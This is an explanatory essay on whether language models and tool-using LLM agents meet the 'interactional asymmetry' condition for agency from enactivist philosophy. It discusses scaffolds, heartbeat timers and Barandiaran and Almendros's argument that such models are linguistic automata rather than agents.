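# Do language models and AI agents start and steer their own interactions? The interactional asymmetry condition for agency

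## Language models, agent scaffolds and the question of who starts an interaction

Interactional asymmetry is a condition that some cognitive scientists and philosophers place on agency. A system meets it when the system itself, rather than its surroundings, is the active source of changes in how the two interact. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) proposes it as one of three necessary conditions for agency and illustrates it with cases such as a bacterium, a kitten and a patient with tremors. The paper does not discuss what the software industry now calls an "agent", which is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots) connected to tools so that it can carry out tasks on a computer. It is hard to say whether such systems meet the condition, partly because their activity begins in very different ways.

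An ordinary chatbot produces output only when someone writes to it, so the user seems to start every exchange. The start-up Bottleneck Labs describes a different kind of system in *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*. The company connected one of OpenAI's models to a Mac mini, an email account, $350 and a small iPhone app that was already in the App Store, and gave it the prompt "Grow this business as much as possible, now." After this eight-word prompt, the system worked for 24 hours and made 1,129 tool calls, most of them shell commands. The business did badly, with the app going from 61 users to 66 and bringing in no new revenue. Other systems need no new message at all, because a timer starts them every half hour. It is not obvious whether the activity of these systems originates with the person who typed the instruction, the timer, or the system itself.

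### Language models, prompts and tokens

A language model is a very large mathematical function, fitted to a great deal of text. It takes in some text, called the prompt, and gives a probability for each possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Software picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the function again on the longer text. This process, called autoregression, repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

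The function's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed when people use the finished model, however long the conversation lasts. In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write the exchange as f(p) → a, where f is the model, p the prompt and a the answer, and describe language models as "memory-less functions". A call doesn't change the model, so anything a later call needs from an earlier one has to be in the later prompt.

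Users of a chatbot rarely notice this, because the chat software resends the conversation each time. *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example. A programmer sends the greeting "Hello, Claude", which comes to 12 tokens with its formatting, and gets 6 tokens back. To continue, the programmer sends the greeting, the model's reply and a new question together in one request of 30 tokens. Anthropic notes that programmers can also write the earlier replies themselves. The model has no record of its own to check them against. A feature now in beta can store the conversation on the company's side so programmers don't have to resend it, but it deletes the stored text within an hour of last use, and the storage is part of the service around the model. Resending probably also explains the 320.7 million prompt tokens used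 in a day in the Bottleneck Labs experiment. That is about 284,000 for every tool call, far more new text than a day's commands could plausibly have produced.

Between calls, no computation takes place for this conversation, although the company's servers are processing other people's prompts. If the user never returns, the model will never run again for this conversation.

### What a scaffold adds

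Engineers wrap ordinary software around the model so that it can work unattended for a day. The software calls the model, runs its tool requests, stores its notes and calls it again. In the broad sense, "scaffold" means all of this software, but terminology varies. Van Duijn and colleagues call it a harness and define an agentic language model as the model plus its harness. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, uses "harness" only for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the part that supplies tools and memory.

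The scaffold runs the model in a loop. It calls the model, carries out the action that the output specifies, adds the result to the next prompt and calls the model again, without anyone having to type anything in between. A tool is any program that the scaffold will run on request, such as a web browser, a calculator or an email client. The model itself only emits tokens, so a tool call is a stretch of output in an agreed format that the scaffold recognises and executes.

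Stored notes make up for the missing memory. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Bau Lab at Northeastern University, explains how this works in OpenClaw, an open-source program that links a language model to messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Each agent has a folder of plain text files, with one for personality and values, one for rules of conduct, one for long-term memory and one for each day's log. At every turn the scaffold copies the rules of conduct into the prompt, and they include an instruction to open the personality and memory files. The model can edit all of these files through its tools, so text it writes on Monday can shape what it writes on Friday, even though its weights have not changed.

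The trigger is whatever starts a run of the model. It is usually a user's message, but it can also be an outside event or a timer. Anthropic's scheduled tasks, for example, can start when another program calls them or when something happens on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss code. OpenClaw's documentation page *Heartbeat* describes a timer that runs the model every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some kinds of account). Each time, the scaffold sends the model a fixed text in the place where a user's message would go. The text directs the model to a checklist file, if there is one, and ends with "If nothing needs attention, reply HEARTBEAT_OK." The scaffold normally discards that reply, and the owner sees nothing. If the checklist file exists but is empty, the scaffold skips the call to save money. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* documents a similar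 timer that resumes an idle session in another agent program without any new message.

With a heartbeat, a person sets the interval, either directly or by leaving a default in place. Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, can let the model set it instead. If a user starts a repeating task without giving an interval, the model's output after each round sets the delay before the next one, from a minute to an hour, and includes a reason. The wait is short while a test is finishing, for example, and longer when nothing is pending. The output can also end the loop. If it neither sets a delay nor ends the loop, the scaffold schedules one more round about 20 minutes later, and stops if that round schedules nothing further. A loop expires after seven days. When the user supplies no task, the model gets a built-in prompt to continue unfinished work, look after the current code changes and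 tidy up, and according to Anthropic it "does not start new initiatives outside that scope".

The self-scheduled wake-up is a mixed case. The model's output determines whether and when the next call happens, but within a loop that a user started and for purposes that someone other than the model wrote down. One could call this initiative or a more elaborate way of following an instruction. Choosing between these descriptions requires an account of what makes a system the source of its own activity.

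### Enactivism and the three conditions

Barandiaran and colleagues' account comes from a tradition closely tied to enactivism, the view that mind arises from the activity by which a system maintains itself and engages with its world. The standard example is a living cell, a network of chemical reactions that makes and repairs its own parts, including its membrane. The cell falls apart unless it keeps exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings, so some surroundings are good for it and others bad, whether or not anyone is observing. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom the paper quotes, held that people confer an identity on an artefact, whereas an organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject". Barandiaran and colleagues look for a kind of organisation that living things display but that other things might in principle share, so being alive is not itself a requirement.

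They set three conditions for agency. The individuality condition requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings by its own activity, not by an observer's choice. A gas held together only by its container does not meet this condition. Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the active source of changes in how it and its environment are coupled, meaning how each influences the other. A kitten being warmed by its mother does not meet this condition, because the mother drives the exchange. The normativity condition requires that the interaction can succeed or fail by standards the system itself generates. The tremors of Parkinson's disease do not meet this condition because no such standard applies to them, even though the patient's own body produces them. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions.

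Interactional asymmetry is the condition that bears most directly on who starts an interaction, although it means more than going first. It also has the advantage of not presupposing a human mind. Philosophers have tended to model agency on human intentional action, and Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that this makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms. With that starting point, we would first have to settle whether a language model has intentions. The 2009 conditions let us start with the more modest questions of how the system is organised and what changes what.

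### Earlier definitions in AI research

Researchers who built software and robots in the 1990s had already come close to the same idea. Tim Smithers, whose definition Barandiaran and colleagues quote, wrote in 1995 that agents can "initiate, sustain, and maintain" a continuous exchange with their surroundings, and that doing so is essential to how they normally work. The same year, Wooldridge and Jennings's survey *Intelligent agents*, which became a standard reference, listed four properties of an agent in a weak sense. Such an agent works without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds to changes around it, and is proactive, meaning that it pursues goals by "taking the initiative" rather than only responding.

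Other definitions required much less. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook counted anything as an agent if it can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that if input counts as sensing and output as acting, every program is an agent. They went through ten definitions, and their recurring test case was a payroll program, which nobody wants to call an agent. They excluded it because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it does not persist but runs once and then "goes into a coma, waiting to be called again". Discussing an IBM definition that required only "some degree of independence", they wondered whether the payroll program would qualify if it called itself on a certain day of the month. They left that question open,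 and a heartbeat raises nearly the same one.

A language model without a scaffold resembles the payroll program on both counts. In a loop, the results of its actions return in the next prompt, and the loop runs for hours or days. An LLM agent would therefore probably satisfy Franklin and Graesser's definition of an autonomous agent as a system that senses and acts on its environment over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so as to affect what it senses later. They allowed that another agent may have designed that agenda. But they also accepted that a thermostat satisfies the definition, so satisfying it shows little about where a system's activity comes from.

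Barandiaran and colleagues objected more generally that most such definitions use words like "perceive", "act" and "goal", which are as unclear as "agent" itself. "Taking the initiative" is similarly unclear, because it seems to describe both a program that sends its owner an unprompted message at nine every morning and an ordinary alarm clock.

### Two uses of the word "agent"

Engineers today use "agent" for a system built in a particular way. For van Duijn and colleagues, agents perform actions, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt what they do next. Reid and colleagues use this feedback loop to decide whether a system counts as an AI agent. When they write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces output people would associate with planning if a human had produced it, and they imply nothing about understanding or intent. An LLM agent in this sense is a language model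 that runs in a loop with tools, so one can tell whether something is an LLM agent from how it is built.

An agent in the strict sense is a system that meets all three of the 2009 conditions. This use of the word is independent of its use in "LLM agent". A bacterium is an agent in the strict sense, though it contains no language model. A programming assistant that works through the night is an LLM agent, but it may or may not meet the three conditions, and the product's name isn't evidence either way.

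Whether an agent starts its own interactions also depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the model alone, the heartbeat timer belongs to its environment, and the environment starts every run. If the system includes the scaffold, the timer is one of its parts, and the run starts from inside. Van Duijn and colleagues meet the same ambiguity when they discuss techniques in which a model criticises and revises its own output. They write that whether the model or the harness does the reflecting is "a matter for debate". An engineer can draw the boundary wherever it is convenient, but the individuality condition in the 2009 account excludes boundaries that depend on an observer's convenience.

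## What interactional asymmetry requires

A swimmer pushes the water, and the water pushes back just as hard. A cell and the pond around it exchange salts, sugar and heat in both directions. Neither side of these exchanges is physically special, yet most people would say that the swimmer is doing something and the water isn't. Barandiaran and colleagues considered explaining this difference by energy or by statistical influence, but set both aside in favor of a third explanation.

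### Two rejected answers

According to the energy answer, the agent is whatever powers the activity. Several theoretical biologists, including Stuart Kauffman, developed this idea around 2000, and it fits cells well. When a cell uses energy to pump ions out through its membrane, against the direction they would drift, the pumping is something the cell does. If water floods in until the cell bursts, the bursting is not the cell's action, because the cell used no energy to cause it.

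A gliding bird doesn't fit an account of asymmetry based on energy. The wind carries the bird and supplies nearly all the energy, while the bird makes slight wing movements that determine where it ends up. Gliding towards a target still seems to be an action, but an energy budget would attribute it mostly to the wind. One could reply that the small wing movements are what really cause the bird to reach the target. Barandiaran and colleagues agree that this sounds right, but they point out that it relies on a different notion of cause, one that isn't based on how much energy the movements take.

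The statistical answer uses influence instead of energy. Suppose we record the states of a system and its surroundings over time. If changes in the system regularly come before changes in the surroundings and help predict them, the system looks like the source of the interaction. Researchers have several measures for this, such as mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

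One technical worry is that these measures usually assume data whose statistics stay constant over time and relationships that are close to linear. The main objection is that a measure taken over a whole event would hardly register a brief difference in how it began. Suppose one person dives off a cliff into the sea and another falls off it. From 20 metres up, both are in the air for about two seconds, during which gravity, air resistance and wind almost entirely determine how both bodies move. They differ only in the split second before, when one jumped and the other slipped.

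This example is less decisive than the bird. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls might reveal the difference, so the example mostly shows that influence is hard to detect in a single event. But it also suggests looking for influence in small, brief contributions that decide which forces will dominate afterwards, like those of the diver and the bird's wings.

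### Modulation

Their own answer is that an agent modulates its coupling with the environment, which means that it changes some of the conditions under which the two influence each other. They describe this as a weaker notion than causation, but a less problematic one, and write it as three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), with p ∈ Q

S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment, each a list of the quantities that describe it at a given moment. The left-hand sides, dS/dt and dE/dt, are the rates at which these states change, and the rules F and G give those rates. The two coupling equations are symmetrical because both rules take S and E as inputs. Q is the set of conditions and constraints under which the rules hold, including constraints inside each system. The symbol p stands for the conditions in Q that the agent can alter at the time, and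 Δp is the change in them. H is the rule that gives this change, and T is the interval during which it applies. The asymmetry is in the modulation equation, where H takes only S as input and not E.

Before the jump, S includes the diver's posture, muscle tension and speed, and E includes the rock, the air and the sea. Q includes gravity, the weight of the diver's limbs and the solid ground underfoot. Under these conditions, the coupling equations describe the diver standing still, pressing on the rock while the rock presses back. Then, over perhaps half a second (T), a sequence of muscle movements (changes in S) takes the diver over the edge. The diver's relation to the ground is p, and Δp is the loss of contact. The coupling equations still hold, but with Q changed they describe free fall.

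The same notation distinguishes the diver from the person who falls. Both end up with the same p and drop in the same way, so recordings of them in the air would look alike. They differ in what the change in p depended on. If the second person lost contact because the edge crumbled, the change depended on E. Context matters too, because the diver's muscle movements would have produced only a hop three metres back from the edge.

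The equations do not require the agent to move first. S depends on E through the first coupling equation, so the diver may jump because somebody shouted. The shout changes the diver's state, which changes the contact with the ground. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) gives the example of a whispered word that carries about a billionth of a joule and may set millions of people moving towards another country. Pushing the same bodies there would take at least a billion joules. The whisper triggers the journey, but the travellers generate and direct the movement. Whether an activity has an outside trigger therefore does not by itself determine whether the system qualifies.

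Many coupled systems have nothing that corresponds to the modulation equation. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam can fall into step because each affects the other through the wood, but neither can change how the beam connects them. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) uses synchronising pendulums to discuss the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that describes organisms as keeping themselves within the states expected of them. In that framework, one can describe each pendulum as inferring the other's hidden state, even though it cannot actively change their connection. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues had argued that the principle's mathematics only covers systems whose interactions with the environment are symmetrical, so it cannot represent agency at all. *The Problem of Meaning* treats that conclusion as premature and holds that models in which a system selects actions by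 their expected future results may capture the asymmetry, though nobody had yet built the models that would settle the matter.

However, some very simple devices seem to satisfy the modulation equation. As a room cools, the metal strip in a thermostat bends and closes a contact, which turns on the heater. The state of the device reliably changes the conditions of its exchange with the room. If a thermostat is not an agent, it must be for some reason other than the equation.

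A deeper difficulty is that p is supposed to be a condition of the interaction, but a modeller can often choose to treat it as a variable within the interaction instead. One could add the diver's position relative to the edge to the list of variables and write a rule for how it changes with S and E. All the equations would then be of the same kind, and the asymmetry would disappear. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that some constraints resist this treatment. For example, the ground stops a body from sinking but does not hold it in place, and no single equation between positions can express that. In their conclusion, however, they accept that the choice between parameter and variable is often up to the modeller, and they call for a more principled criterion. They had hoped for a definition that one could apply almost automatically to a model with unlabelled variables. The three equations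 do not provide one, because the distinction they express between system, environment and conditions has to be justified on other grounds.

### The test cases

Barandiaran and colleagues apply their three conditions to five cases.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source of the interaction? | Does the interaction answer to its own norms? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, the container sets its limits | No | No | No |
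| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes, it makes and maintains its own membrane | No, its organisation does not drive the flow | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes, the movements come from the person's own body | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother drives the exchange | Yes, the kitten has to stay warm to live | No |
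| Bacterium climbing a food gradient, guided by its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tremor meets the asymmetry condition, so a system can be the active source of an interaction without aiming at anything. Evidence of asymmetry is therefore not evidence of goals, and showing that a system has no goals of its own does not by itself show that its environment drives it.

Benefiting from an interaction doesn't show that a system drives it. The kitten fails the asymmetry condition because its mother does the warming, even though the kitten's own body sets the standard by which warmth is good for it. A patient on an operating table is in the same position.

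Under the full definition, a system is an agent "for a particular coupling". The verdict in the table applies only to the warming, so it does not show that kittens are not agents. A kitten that crawls across the box to reach its mother is modulating a coupling of its own. A system may therefore be the active source of one interaction and a passive party to another at the same time.

### How high the bar is

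The condition is weak in some respects. A system only has to be able to modulate its coupling at certain times, not continuously, and in the extreme case the only modulation available to it may be halting an interaction. Much of Q can be outside its control, as gravity is for the diver. The system also doesn't have to supply the energy or be the dominant influence statistically, so one that is carried along nearly all the time could still meet the condition.

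The condition is demanding in other respects. An agent must modulate its coupling "systematically and repeatedly", so one lucky modulation is not enough. The modulation must also come from the agent as a whole. Barandiaran and colleagues exclude systems driven by an internal module, and they argue for this in a footnote to their full definition. If one part regulates the system by a fixed norm and nothing the rest does can affect that part, it acts on the rest as an external constraint, even though it is inside the same body. Only regulation that emerges from the parts together can be sensitive to norms that concern the whole. A heart pacemaker that fires at one unchanging rate would be a simple example of a fixed controller, and the heartbeat timer in a scaffold looks like another.

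The footnote presents this as close to a logical necessity, but its argument doesn't support the full conclusion. The argument works only against a controller whose norm is fixed and independent of everything else, while the conclusion excludes any subsystem in charge of regulation, including one that the rest of the system continually reshapes. The argument doesn't count against a brain, for example, which regulates much of what a body does while hunger, hormones and fatigue keep altering it.

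Reflexes are a harder case, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether they meet the condition. A reflex may protect an animal well while operating independently of the rest of it. Their standard example, the bacterium in the table, raises a similar problem. Its swimming depends on its metabolism, so the cell's condition affects where it goes. But bacteria can also swim towards a chemical by a mechanism that works the same way whether or not the cell can use that chemical. An observer with a microscope might see no difference between the two kinds of swimming, but only the metabolism-dependent kind clearly involves the whole organism. This is one reason Barandiaran and colleagues trust the study of a system's internal organisation more than the study of its behaviour.

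The whole-system requirement also makes Parkinson's tremor hard to classify. The tremor results from a fault in part of the nervous system, so one would expect it to fail the condition. The table counts it as passing because the person is the "energetic and dynamic source" of the movements, but this brings back the energy criterion that the gliding bird example was supposed to rule out. The paper seems to contain two versions of the condition. The weaker one requires the change in coupling to originate somewhere within the system. The stronger one requires it to come from the system's organisation as a whole, which already covers much of what normativity was meant to add. The weaker version fits the table and keeps the three conditions distinct, so it is probably best to use it for interactional asymmetry and treat the whole-system requirement as a demand on agency overall.

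### Why individuality comes first

The equations depend on a prior division between S and E, and redrawing it can change the verdict, as with the heartbeat timer. If the kitten and its mother count as a single system, that system warms itself. For this reason, Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as a precondition of the other two requirements. Until a system has a boundary of its own, it makes little sense to ask whether it or its environment changed the coupling. The thermostat fails the individuality requirement because the people who built it and use it decided what belongs to it.

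Their full definition offers a test for where an individual ends and its environment begins. An individual is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The environment is whatever interacts with the network without belonging to it. A plant depends on sunlight, but the Sun doesn't depend on the plant, so the Sun is part of the plant's environment. A desk, a lamp and a computer may make up a workplace, but they aren't an individual, because none of them would decay faster without the others. This test overlaps somewhat with asymmetry, because an individual's actions can help to maintain it. A bacterium's swimming, for example, brings in the food that keeps its internal processes going.

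This test does not require a system to be alive. Barandiaran and colleagues allow the processes to be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and movement, or social habits. They do regard being alive as sufficient for agency, at least where an organism has to regulate its interactions to survive.

A habit shows how this might work without metabolism. Someone who smokes with every morning coffee sustains the habit by practising it, and the habit dies out if they stop for long enough. Egbert (2018), in *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, applied the 2009 definition to a computer model of this kind of process. The sensors and motors of a simple simulated robot were connected to a medium that the robot's activity reshaped, so patterns of behaviour could sustain themselves. Egbert argues that certain structures within the simulation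 qualify as autonomous individuals and adapt to environmental changes in ways that benefit their viability. He compares this adaptation with the metabolism-dependent and metabolism-independent kinds of bacterial swimming. The candidate individual here is a pattern of activity, and its boundary need not be the robot's casing.

Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, extends the point to groups of people and to combinations of a person and a machine. She argues that both can meet the three conditions without being alive as wholes. But they can do so because of their living members, so the argument doesn't directly support the claim that a machine alone could meet the conditions. She is more doubtful about artificial systems because a designer always sets their boundaries. Barandiaran makes a similar point about robots, which need people to design them and keep them in existence. Both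 objections concern individuality, which a system must have before we can ask whether it, as an agent, was the source of a change in its interactions. A robot might repeatedly change how it interacts with its surroundings and still not meet this precondition.

### Revisions since 2009

Energy has partly returned to discussions of the condition. In his 2025 paper, Barandiaran renames the requirement "causal asymmetry", although he and his colleagues had deliberately chosen something weaker than causation. He adds in a footnote that agents channel energy into work that helps build the constraints that channel energy. Tomczyk goes further and writes that an agent must acquire and accumulate the energy for the behaviour that sustains it. If this were a condition on every action, it would matter for any machine that runs on mains electricity. The gliding bird still counts against applying it that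 widely. A bird needs food to have working wings, but it does not follow that it has to power each flight. Barandiaran calls the energy cycle particularly relevant to the most basic, metabolic agents, which suggests that the cycle explains how they exist and keep going more than it explains which of their movements are actions.

The new name could mislead, as one of Barandiaran's own examples shows. He writes that a tornado has "a genuine causal asymmetry" because it produces changes in its surroundings that the same air could not produce before. But he does not consider it a full agent, because it disappears when the temperature or pressure changes and can do nothing to prevent this. His simplest positive case is a protocell, a precursor of the living cell, whose membrane regulates how much food comes in and how much waste goes out. The protocell changes its surroundings far less than a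 tornado does, but it controls some of the conditions it depends on. So the condition in the 2025 account still depends on modulation, despite its new name.

McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, accepts the 2009 condition but draws a conclusion that Barandiaran and colleagues had not stressed. If agency consists in modulating a coupling, and a coupling has two sides, then agency arises in the interaction rather than inside the agent. The agent keeps a special role, since changes in its state are what alter the terms of the exchange, but what it can do depends on its situation. McGann thinks this applies to norms as well. Whether a tailor has cut a piece of cloth well depends on the fabric, the customs of the trade and next season's fashions, not all of which are in the tailor's head. Barandiaran and colleagues had allowed for social norms, but only if the individual internalises them and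 success or failure has some effect on that individual. McGann's looser version would be easier to meet for a system that worked to standards other people maintain.

He also observes that the 2009 paper deals with the simplest case, a single agent in a world without other agents, whereas most real agents live among others. Hanne De Jaegher and Tom Froese argued the same year that a social interaction can acquire a momentum of its own, which limits what the participants do but also lets them do things neither could do alone. A conversation, for example, may go in a direction that neither speaker was steering it. It may then be a mistake to expect one party to be the source of every change, even if both are agents.

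Some later authors want a looser concept of agency, and others want a stricter one. In *Interactive agential dynamics*, Brancazio (2023) proposes that an agent is any individual that is the causal source of asymmetry in setting itself apart from its environment and acting towards it. This definition doesn't require cognition and, unlike the 2009 one, doesn't list norms as a separate condition. Brancazio is interested in "active matter", which means collections of self-propelled units such as starlings, bacteria, oil droplets and microscopic particles with two chemically different faces. Groups of the non-living units can follow temperature gradients and get round obstacles, which from the outside looks much like what the bacterium does. The broad concept is useful for comparing flocks with droplets, but less so for deciding whether the droplets have anything at stake, which was the purpose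 of the 2009 norms condition.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, take a stricter view. They class the 2009 account with theories that identify agency with robust goal-directedness or self-stabilisation, and object that a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can also show stable or recurrent behaviour. This criticism is not very fair to the 2009 definition. A thermostat already fails that definition on two counts, because it does not produce itself or set its own target.

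Their positive proposal separates a goal-directed system, which recovers after a disturbance, from an agent, which adjusts its coupling before the relevant future state has fully arrived. A cell that expelled salt once too much had entered would be recovering, while one that reduced its intake as the concentration outside began to rise would be anticipating. This anticipation has to come from an organisation that the system itself produces and maintains, and that its history has shaped. They do not mean that the cell contains a separate forecasting device, or that an observer can predict what it will do. The system also has to be able to revise how its sensing connects to its responses, so fixed feedback between variables that somebody else has chosen is not enough.

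It is less clear how much of this is new. Ezequiel Di Paolo, who co-wrote the 2009 paper *Defining Agency*, had earlier defined adaptivity as the capacity to tell whether one's state is heading towards the limit of viability and to act before reaching it. *Defining Agency* draws on that work when it says that an action begins when a system senses a negative tendency. A system that responds to a tendency is already responding to something that hasn't happened yet. The demand for revisability is the stronger addition, because a bacterium could detect a worsening trend with a mechanism that never changes during its life. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose several experimental signatures for telling such cases apart, including whether present action depends on future-oriented structure that the system itself generates. They describe their thresholds as conceptual so far and hold that no single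 signature would be sufficient.

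## The 2024 arguments that language models are automata, not agents

Barandiaran, first author of *Defining Agency*, applied its three conditions to language models fifteen years later in *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024; journal version 2025). The paper concludes that systems such as ChatGPT are not agents in the strict sense. It argues that models fail the individuality and normativity conditions outright but fail interactional asymmetry only "partially". It does not define partial failure, and this causes much of the difficulty in its argument.

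Barandiaran and Almendros begin with a theory that they think makes agency too easy to attain. On this theory, having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, as someone does when they read that it will rain and pick up an umbrella. A language model would easily qualify, because it can draw the same inference, and the person hasn't looked at the sky either. But someone may reach for a bicycle or be pushed towards it by a gust of wind, and only the reaching is an action. Barandiaran and Almendros hold that a system's output is not an action merely because the system produced it, so they turn to the 2009 conditions for agency.

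### The verdict on each condition

To meet the individuality condition, a model would have to produce itself, or at least keep itself going. Instead, people and machines keep it in existence, and what it does has no direct effect on whether it continues to exist. Its output does help to keep it in service, since a company would withdraw a model nobody used, but the company does the maintaining, just as a carmaker keeps a popular make in production. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text passing through, the weights that transform the text, or the hardware, which works in the same way whatever it is processing.

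On normativity, they argue that a living agent's standard of success comes from its risk of falling apart, which ChatGPT does not face. Engineers, not the model, choose the error measure that training reduces. As a symptom of missing norms, they point out that models can often find mistakes in their earlier output when asked, but never do so otherwise.

This symptom fits newer models less well. Barandiaran and Almendros report that newer "reasoning" models have planning and self-checking built in, so a model may correct a mistake halfway through a reply without a new prompt. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) separate whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the criteria come from the system, and they answer no to both for language models. The first answer is hard to defend for a model that checks its work as it goes, but the second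 doesn't depend on the first, just as a pupil who marks her own homework with the teacher's answer sheet is still using the teacher's standard.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models don't meet the interactional asymmetry condition. They give three reasons, which differ a good deal in strength: the prompt drives the model, the model has no internal state, and it has no norms of its own to guide the exchange. They compare the model to something rolling downhill after an initial push, along a path that is fixed except for chance.

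### What the prompt does and doesn't show

An agent can meet the condition even when something outside it triggers its action, as the examples of the diver who hears a shout and the travellers who hear a whisper showed. A prompt coming first therefore does not by itself disqualify a model. The summary of the 2024 argument is stricter than the 2009 definition because it requires an agent to be "the origin and sustained source of its interaction". Under the 2009 definition, an agent did not have to go first or modulate the interaction all the time.

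Barandiaran and Almendros also make the stronger claim that the prompt drives the model "fully". People who hear a whisper bring memories, debts and moods to it, so two people may respond differently, and one person's response may change from one day to the next. A model has the same weights for every prompt and keeps no trace of earlier ones. In the 2009 notation, a change in the coupling has to depend on S, the state of the agent. If each prompt sets all of S, then a change that depends only on S still depends on the environment, which supplied the prompt. This is probably the best version of their argument, and it relies much more on the missing internal state than on the prompt.

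One problem with this argument is that the model's weights also contribute to its answer. Two models will answer the same prompt differently, so the answer depends partly on the system, even if its weights never change in use. But this doesn't bring the model much closer to agency, since a thermostat also has a fixed structure that affects what it does.

The other, more serious problem is that the prompt is the model's whole input only for the first token. After that, autoregression adds the model's own output, which in a long reply may be far longer than the user's message. Barandiaran and Almendros call this an "externalized" form of feedback and treat it as essential to how models work. Whether a model also has an internal state depends on how it computes each token, but its past output affects what it does next either way.

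They base their concession on this feedback. They list five ways in which engineers extend models into so-called agents: added memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools, and interaction with other models. They write that with such extensions, autoregression shifts the asymmetry towards the model, which can "partially escape" its downhill path by rewriting the landscape it rolls through. For example, a plan written at the start of a task changes the conditions under which the model produces everything after it, which is close to what the 2009 paper meant by modulation.

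Their comparison of a model to Leonard Shelby also supports the concession. Shelby, the main character of the film *Memento*, cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to keep track of his goals. They say he uses the notes to regain the agency he lost, and a scaffold gives a model similar notes. The comparison suggests that keeping memory outside the head does not by itself rule out agency, though it does not make the model an agent, since Shelby is a living man who had aims before he had notes.

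Barandiaran and Almendros still deny that an extended model is an agent, but their reason is now that it lacks individuality and norms. At this stage of the argument, they rely very little on the model's failure to meet the asymmetry condition.

### Counting norms twice

The remaining 2024 argument that models fail the asymmetry condition is that they have no norms of their own to guide their interaction. But the 2009 paper already has a separate condition for norms. A Parkinson's tremor follows no norm, yet it passes the asymmetry condition because the movements come from the person's own body. If lacking norms were enough to fail asymmetry, the tremor would fail too. And if a model fails both conditions because of the same defect, the second failure is not additional evidence against it.

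Barandiaran and Almendros could respond that they are using a stronger notion of asymmetry. When they restate the 2009 account, they say that a system regulates its coupling according to norms set by its own self-production. The full definition of agency does require this, but a system can fail to meet the full definition and still meet the asymmetry condition. If asymmetry already includes norms, it is no longer a separate condition. It would also be impossible to describe a system as driving its interactions without having anything at stake in them, which is how someone might want to describe an LLM agent.

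A better reply appeals to individuality instead of norms. Someone with a tremor has a body that maintains itself, so the movement comes from that person in a definite sense. A language model does not make its own boundary, so whether the model or its environment caused a change depends only on where an observer draws the line between them. On this view, only an individual can be the source of a change, and the tremor is not a counterexample because it belongs to an individual.

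This reply fits the 2009 paper well, which treated individuality as a precondition of the other conditions, but it proves too much. If nothing is there to be the source, then either a model fails the asymmetry condition completely or the question doesn't arise, and no amount of memory or planning could shift the asymmetry "towards the transformer". Barandiaran and Almendros therefore cannot both rely on this reply and keep their concession as it stands.

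The asymmetry condition could still be applied conditionally. If we stipulate that the model, or the model with its scaffold, is the system, we can ask how far changes in its interactions depend on what happens inside that boundary. The answer may well be a matter of degree. This question has an empirical answer whether or not the system made the boundary itself. Strong dependence would show that the stipulated system drives its exchanges, but not that it is an agent in the strict sense.

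### Operations, automata and a library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros want to say what language models are, as well as what they are not. They think dismissing models as "stochastic parrots", a well-known phrase for programs that stitch words together by probability, is also a mistake. Unlike models, parrots are living agents with a habitat and social lives, but models can do many things that parrots can't.

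Their alternative starts from a distinction between operations and actions. An operation is a sequence of events that somebody can interpret as leading to some end state. Its definition comes from outside, whereas an action is defined by the agent performing it. They use "task" for anything that can be either. For example, adding up a restaurant bill is an operation when a till does it and an action when a waiter does.

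A parallel distinction is between automatic systems, which can run through a complicated series of operations without human intervention, and autonomous systems, which also define their own identity and norms. By this standard, the Bottleneck Labs system was highly automatic, but the fact that it worked for a day on one short prompt doesn't show whether it was autonomous. Barandiaran and Almendros noted that models still did far worse than people on tests of agent-like work. LLM agents have improved enormously since, but the conclusion that they aren't agents depends on how they are organised, so better performance can't overturn it.

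Barandiaran and Almendros therefore call a language model a linguistic automaton: it carries out operations on language, and people can command it in ordinary language instead of code. They also call it a "library-that-talks", because training compresses an enormous body of human writing into a system that can reply. Much of the sense of talking to someone comes from the human side. People can hold an imaginary conversation with an absent friend by filling in the friend's part. ChatGPT's replies come from outside the user, but the user still imagines the partner. If this is right, the feeling that a chatbot has taken the initiative is poor evidence that it has.

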